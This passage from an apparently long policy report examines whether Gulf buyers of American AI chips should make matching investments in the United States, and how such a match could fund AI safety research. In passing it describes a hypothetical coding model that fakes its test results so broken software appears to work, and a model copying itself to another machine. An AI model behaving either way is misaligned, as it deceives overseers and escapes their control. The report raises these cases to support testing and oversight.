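American companies can also use chips in the Gulf. If OpenAI trains a model partly in Abu Dhabi, American capability grows without any new construction in America. This weakens both the argument for matching and the fear that exports will transfer frontier capability to other countries.

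### Three cases

Suppose the world has 40 gigawatts of AI compute, of which 28.8 gigawatts, or 72%, are in the United States. The 40 is invented, but Epoch AI puts the total in the tens of gigawatts. The UAE then builds its full 5 gigawatts and has to match them in the United States. American companies own four-fifths of the chips in the UAE, in line with the reported licensing plan. For simplicity, they also own all the compute in the United States and none in other countries.

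| | In the United States | World | American share by location | American share by ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the Emirati data centres | 28.8 GW | 40 GW | 72% | 72% |
| All matched investment additional | 33.8 GW | 50 GW | 68% | 76% |
| None additional | 28.8 GW | 45 GW | 64% | 73% |
| American building limited by power | 28.8 GW | 45 GW | 64% | 73% |

Even if every dollar is additional and builders face no shortages, the American share by location falls from 72% to 68%. A one-for-one match adds equally to both countries, which pulls the American share towards half. To hold a share s steady, each gigawatt abroad needs a match of

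k = s ÷ (1 − s)

gigawatts at home. With s at 72%, k is about 2.6, so the UAE would have to pay for almost 13 gigawatts in America to build 5 at home. Stargate UAE costs a reported $30 billion per gigawatt. At that price the bill for the American side would be about $390 billion, against $150 billion for a one-for-one match.

If none of the investment is additional, the American share by location drops to 64%. With 40% additional, it would be about 66%.

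If power limits American construction, the location figures are the same, but for a different reason. Even if the investment is entirely new money, developers can't connect more data centres to the grid, so the money raises the price of sites that are already connected. American companies own 32.8 gigawatts with the Emirati sites and 28.8 without them, so all of the gain is abroad. An American power shortage is therefore a good reason to export chips but a poor reason to demand matching investment at home.

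The match could be more useful if it paid for electricity. At an assumed $3 billion per gigawatt, a tenth of a $150 billion match would buy 5 gigawatts of generation. Gas turbines and permits also have waiting lists, so the plants might come late. Still, the Japanese and South Korean money going into American gas plants under the tariff deals addresses the shortage more directly than shares in an existing data-centre company do.

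A chip shortage would be worse for the United States. If the world total stayed at 40 gigawatts and the Emirati chips came proportionally from everyone else, America would have 25.2 gigawatts, or 63% of the total. Matched money couldn't replace the chips America lost unless it was used to outbid buyers in other countries. American companies would still own 73% of the total, because they would own most of the chips in the UAE.

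In each of these cases, the American share by ownership stays the same or rises, while the share by location falls. People who worry about the frontier moving and people who don't may therefore agree on the facts but disagree about which share matters. The ownership figures depend on American companies getting four-fifths of the chips. If G42 and other Emirati buyers got half of the chips, the American share by ownership in the "none additional" case would be about 70%.

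A quota would control location more reliably than a match. The diffusion rule, which was never enforced, required American companies with its broadest authorisation to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. Patel and colleagues expected the largest companies to meet the 50% requirement easily. The 7% limit would have been tighter, because American companies would have needed about 57 gigawatts worldwide to own 4 gigawatts in the UAE, and the whole world has less than that in this example. A quota works whether money, power or chips are scarce, but it brings in no investment and annoys the countries it restricts.

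The war could also change the cases by leaving the Gulf states less money to invest. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* cites a Reuters report that three Gulf states were reviewing how to use their sovereign wealth, though Saudi Arabia and the UAE said their long-term plans hadn't changed. Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* finds that Gulf finances are tighter but the reasons for building still hold. A fund with less to invest may rebuild at home first, and the American half of the bargain would be easier to postpone.

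### Buyers who cannot match

A poorer country that wants its own AI data centre may have to borrow to meet a matching requirement. In the earlier example, borrowing could add a third to the price of its chips. The country can instead go without, rent computing power from abroad or look for a Chinese supplier.

Many countries lacked frontier AI capability before anyone proposed investment matching. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* reports that countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. Data centres in sub-Saharan Africa therefore need costly backup power, whatever the chips cost. Matching would add another obstacle for these countries, though probably a small one compared with unreliable electricity. It would matter more to a middle-income country that has reliable power and a large project but no sovereign wealth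 fund.

The withdrawn draft made investment a factor only for the largest orders, so a similar rule would spare small buyers. A university or ministry that needs a few hundred chips would face paperwork at most, while buyers with national ambitions could face demands to invest.

Renting chips abroad avoids the import licence and the matching investment. An H100 costs roughly $2 an hour to rent (You), so a research group could rent 100 of them all year for about $1.75 million. Emirati researchers trained their early Falcon model this way. But the renter depends on a foreign company and its government, either of which can end the service, and some countries forbid sending sensitive data abroad.

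A richer partner can also build in the poorer country. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* describes a $1 billion plan for Kenya, announced by Microsoft and G42 in May 2024, that included a data centre and research on AI in local languages. Foreign companies would own the chips in Kenya. Kenyan users would get faster access and perhaps some training, but the owners would still largely decide what to run.

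Strict terms could drive some countries to Chinese suppliers, but China has few chips to offer for large orders. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The Institute for Progress argues that Huawei and its Chinese competitors can't meet even domestic demand.

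The November 2026 rule may tighten that supply further. Chinese companies that lose access to chips in Malaysia or elsewhere will want more of Huawei's output, leaving less to export. Data centres that relied on Chinese tenants will have space to fill, which could make renting cheaper for other customers in the region if Washington licenses the chips.

China could still decide that a few exports were worth the sacrifice. A shipment of several thousand chips would hardly affect Chinese AI companies, but it could equip a small country's government and give Huawei a showcase. Such chips might be good enough for a buyer who only wanted to run existing models. A country can also adopt Chinese AI without buying Chinese chips. The UAE's K2 Think, for example, is built on a Chinese model. A matching requirement is therefore unlikely to send many large buyers to Huawei in the next few years, but the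 United States could lose some small buyers if officials applied the requirement to them.

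## Where AI safety research capacity would end up

A company can train a powerful model without knowing whether it will behave as intended. Safety researchers test, for example, whether a model will help with a cyberattack or hide its mistakes from users, and they look for ways to prevent such behavior. Their capacity depends on skilled people, compute for experiments, access to frontier models, and independence from the developer. A professor with spare chips can't examine a model that its developer hasn't released, while the developer's own team can examine it thoroughly but may not be free to publish what it finds.

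### Who has the people, compute and access

AI companies employ many of the safety researchers and control access to the models, but they publish few staff numbers. About 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4%) work on safety, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. This is one columnist's tally and doesn't clearly define a safety job, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

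The companies have disclosed little about the size of their safety teams. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers, the Future of Life Institute asked how many technical safety staff each company had. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai reported more than ten people, working on immediate product safety. Counting publications is no better, because companies differ in what they choose to publish, as *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out.

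The strongest government team is Britain's AI Security Institute in London, which has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing, and access to leading models before their release. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the government promised it another £120 million, or $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement did not specify how many years this would cover.

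The American equivalent is much smaller, even though American companies make most of the frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn of 2026, when it got a longer name with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). A government loan raised this year's total to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. It also reports that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

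The American centre is independent of the developers, but it is subject to political control. In June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the technology industry, while others hope that closer ties to the White House will bring it more money.

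Outside government, METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own, had about 30 staff in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 20. University groups typically have five to twenty people. All of them depend on developers for early access to models. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it gave outside testers more queries than ordinary customers get but still capped the number. OpenAI said its outside tests finished only after many of its own teams were using the model.

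The Gulf states have no well-known counterpart to these institutes. The ten founding members of an international network of government AI safety institutes, formed in November 2024, included Kenya but no Gulf state. The region does have some safety work, however. G42 has published a safety framework for its own frontier models, and researchers at the UAE's AI university have written Arabic test questions that check whether models refuse harmful requests.

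| | People | Compute | Access to frontier models | Independence from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | About 373 at four companies, by a rough count | The most, shared with other teams | Full, for their own models | None |
| British institute | Over 100 technical staff | Priority on public machines | Before release, by agreement | High |
| American centre | Less than a third of the British staff | No published figure | By voluntary agreement | High, but close to the White House |
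| Independent evaluators | About 30 at METR and 20 at Apollo in 2025 | Mostly rented or donated | By invitation, with limits | Fairly high |
| Universities | Groups of roughly 5 to 20 | Little | Mostly released models | High, except where companies pay |
| Gulf institutions | No published count | Growing quickly | Mostly their own and released models | Low, since the state backs both developers and universities |

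### Security conditions and safety research

Qatar's announced security conditions govern who may enter the data centres, log in or rent the chips. The Commerce Department did not mention any research into how the models trained there behave, nor did it mention such research in its approvals for G42 and Humain. Al Otaiba described the Emirati partnership as a new standard for "securing AI models, chips, data and access", which also refers to keeping unauthorised people out.

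The full agreements aren't public, so they could include a clause on safety testing. But both sides have been keen to advertise their security measures and would have had little reason to keep such a clause secret.

Suppose a data centre has armed guards, verified customers and no links to China. One customer trains a coding model that learns to fake its test results, so that broken software appears to work. The data centre has met every security condition, but the model is still unsafe. Conversely, a spy with a valid badge could steal the weights of a carefully tested model.

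Security can still help safety researchers, because developers are more willing to share unreleased models with a testing team that can protect them. The workload-tracking system that G42 is testing might also record a model copying itself to another machine, but the published terms don't require anyone to check for that.

### How matching could move safety research

The simplest way for matching to add to safety research is through American AI companies. If a Gulf fund buys new shares in one of them, the company has more money for everything, including its safety team. Suppose 40% of a $10 billion match is additional, half of the new money reaches frontier AI companies, and they spend 3.4% of it on safety, in line with the rough staff count. Safety teams would get

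$10 billion × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.034 = $68 million

The companies would spend the remaining $1.93 billion on everything else, including more capable models for the safety teams to test. Most of the $68 million would go to teams in the San Francisco area and London, where these companies do much of their research.

The Emirati investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are well documented, but any estimate of the safety teams' share is a guess. A company might give its safety researchers less compute per person than its other staff, or hire no additional ones. xAI has raised very large sums, partly from MGX, but the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

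Chip exports may also put compute in places where few people are ready to test the models trained or run on it. This matters little for the American-run data centres, because if Microsoft tests a model in the United States and then runs it in Qatar, the tests still apply. But G42 and Qatar's QAI will run their own chips, and they may train models that no outside team has examined. The chip allocations are public, but the shortage of local evaluators is an inference from the lack of any well-known institute. Foreign evaluators could test the models remotely if the companies let them.

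Investors might also influence a company's priorities. In a July 2025 memo that *Wired* obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that Gulf investors could gain some soft power over the company because it would hope for their money in later funding rounds. He still wanted to accept their investment. At least one company therefore took the risk seriously seven months before MGX bought its shares.

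There is no public evidence that MGX has changed any company's safety work. In July 2026 the expert panel gave Anthropic a C+ (the highest overall grade it awarded), OpenAI a C and xAI an F. MGX has invested in all three, so it has shown no obvious preference for or against safety. A small shareholder can't order a company to cut a research team. An investor's influence would be more likely to show in decisions that affect the Gulf directly, such as whether to publish an unflattering study of a model that a Gulf government uses.

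### Offset credit for research and training

Arms buyers have often tried to steer offsets towards research. Under Canada's Industrial and Technological Benefits policy, introduced in 2014, firms that win large defence contracts usually have to do business in Canada worth as much as the contract. The government scores bidders partly on the benefits they offer, including research and training, and gives extra credit for some contributions to small companies and universities. It publishes how much work contractors have promised and completed. Those totals show that money reached Canadian researchers, but not how much of it the contractors would have spent there anyway.

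India relied more on multipliers, and the results were poor. Rules introduced in 2012 gave up to three times the normal credit for technology that the state defence research organisation wanted to acquire. When India bought Rafale fighters, the French aircraft maker Dassault and the missile maker MBDA proposed to meet 30% of their offset obligation by supplying the organisation with advanced technology. The organisation wanted help with a fighter engine, but when the public auditor reported in 2020, the sellers still had not confirmed that they would provide it. The auditor found no case in which a foreign supplier had transferred high technology to Indian industry.

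Even extra offset credit may not persuade a seller to help a future competitor. Safety research should be easier to obtain, because an investor can fund it without revealing its own secrets.

Extra credit has not drawn much offset work into training. In the American data for 1993 to 2015, training earned much more credit per dollar than purchases did, but made up only about 2.5% of the actual value of all offsets. Sellers may have found training hard to arrange, or buyers may have wanted other offsets more.

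For chip buyers, a multiplier would have to be very large. In the earlier example, an investor gives up 13.4 cents for each dollar of additional investment, whereas a research grant costs it the whole dollar. The investor would therefore prefer the grant only if the multiplier were above

1 ÷ 0.134 ≈ 7.5

If only 40% of the investment is additional, the average cost falls to 5.4 cents per dollar, and the multiplier would have to be almost 19. Even with a multiplier of 7.5, $200 million of research grants would replace $1.5 billion of the data-centre investment that Washington wants. Requiring that a fixed share go to research would be much cheaper.

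### Setting aside 2% of a match

Suppose a chip buyer owes $10 billion of matching investment and Washington requires it to give 2% of that, or $200 million, to safety research. At a match ratio of 1, the grants cost the buyer 2% of the price of its chips. They replace investment that would have cost it less, so if all the investment is additional, the buyer's total burden rises from 13.4% of the chip price to about 15.1%. The increase is unlikely to stop a wealthy buyer.

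The sum is large by the standards of government institutes and moderate by those of private donors:

| Yardstick | Amount | What $200 million equals |
|---|---|---|
| American centre's regular budget | $10 million a year | 20 years |
| What the centre would need, by IFP's estimate | At least $84 million a year | Up to 2.4 years |
| British institute's budget | £66 million (about $89 million) a year | 2.3 years |
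| Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments to technical safety, security and building the field | $351 million | 57% |
| Thirteen safety funders' expected giving in 2026 | About $1.85 billion | 11% |

The Institute for Progress (IFP) based its $84 million figure on the tasks that the administration's AI plan gave the centre. The private figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to who funds the field. The $1.85 billion is too high for safety research alone because it counts some grants twice and includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, for catastrophic risks of every kind.

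*A genealogy of AI safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Going by these figures, private donors are probably well ahead again, although the two datasets may not count the same things. The paper found only about $1 million of grants for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which suggests that its funding records are incomplete.

The set-aside comes to $40 million a year over five years. If the UAE instead imported 500,000 chips each year and matched them with $20 billion of investment each year, a 2% set-aside would be $400 million a year, more than four times the British institute's budget.

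Relabelling, which adds nothing to safety research, is the easiest way to defeat the scheme. An AI company could call its content filters safety research, or accept $200 million for its safety team and move $200 million of its own money from that team to products.

Washington could reduce the risk by paying only outside researchers, requiring them to publish, and excluding work on a company's own products. The Future of Life Institute already asks companies in its survey to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research, and an auditor could start from the same distinction. Paying outsiders wouldn't remove the risk completely, because other donors might give less to the organisations that receive the money. But those donors could then support something else, whereas a developer could spend its savings on making its models more capable.

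Skilled staff are harder to find than money. If a researcher costs $400,000 a year, including compute and overheads, $40 million a year pays for 100 researchers, about as many as the British institute has on its technical staff. Spending the $200 million in a single year would require 500 researchers. Organisations devoted to technical safety research employed only about 600 people in 2025, by a count that missed many academics and company employees.

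The field has recently absorbed large sums, though. Manifund lists a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving to an organisation called Resolution and one of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $63 million for 114 organisations in 2026, more than twice the top of its original estimate. These sums show that funders found plenty of projects they considered worth supporting, but they don't prove that the recipients will use the money well.

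People who can choose good projects may be scarcer than projects. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising more than $130 million of grants for AI resilience in June 2026. By November it had not published a list of them and had publicly named only three people on the team. The first instalments would probably be better spent on training programmes and several years of guaranteed funding than on a rush of large grants.

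Money may also become less scarce without any set-aside. In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) warns of a possible "funding shock" and asks how much new money the field could use well. He estimates potential philanthropic spending at $37 billion to $100 billion a year, only part of which would go to AI safety. If even 2% did, the field would receive at least $740 million a year. Another $40 million would then add little unless it paid for something donors can't easily buy.

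If a Gulf fund chose the projects, researchers' dependence on it would be a problem. A researcher hoping to renew a grant might avoid studying G42's models or surveillance by Gulf governments. The UAE's offset programme reportedly paid a Washington think tank, which raises a similar worry.

The buyer could instead pay the full $200 million upfront to a body it doesn't control, so that the buyer has nothing to withhold later. Some funders already take similar precautions. Coefficient Giving invests in some AI companies but by default donates the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from governments or major AI companies, which would presumably prevent it from handling a set-aside from a sovereign fund.

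Where the new capacity ended up would depend largely on who administered the money. The American centre is the obvious candidate, but an administration that can stop it from publishing could also steer its grants. The British institute already leads the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects in it will get up to $165,000 a year each. At that size, $40 million a year could support at least 240 projects in many countries. But Congress might object if a condition on American exports funded research run from London.

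**Access to models** is the problem that money does least to solve. At about $2 an hour per H100, the entire $200 million would rent about 11,400 of these chips for a year, or roughly 1% of Colossus 2's computing power. Outside researchers therefore can't train their own frontier model to study, and need permission to examine someone else's. They can study many questions on models whose weights anyone can download, including several from the UAE, but a new danger may appear first in a model that only its developer can use.

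Washington has more leverage over the Gulf developers than a research fund does. It could make outside testing before release a condition of G42's and QAI's chip licences, alongside the security conditions. The testers would need full access for a fixed number of weeks and the right to publish a summary. The threat of losing chips would give the companies a reason to cooperate, and the testing would be a small burden on them. This condition would not give testers access to American companies' models, because a Gulf fund with a small stake can't grant that access, and the American companies let government testers in voluntarily.

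A buyer could contribute computing power instead of cash. Two per cent of Qatar's allocation is 6,000 chips. If each does the work of 2.4 H100s, renting that much computing power would cost about $250 million a year, more than the entire cash set-aside. Researchers could use the chips for experiments on open models, but American developers might hesitate to send unreleased weights to Qatar.

Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab gives an idea of what companies will offer willingly. HM Treasury is putting £100 million into the lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits let researchers run a model many times, but to find out why it misbehaves, they may also need its weights or training records, which credits don't normally include.
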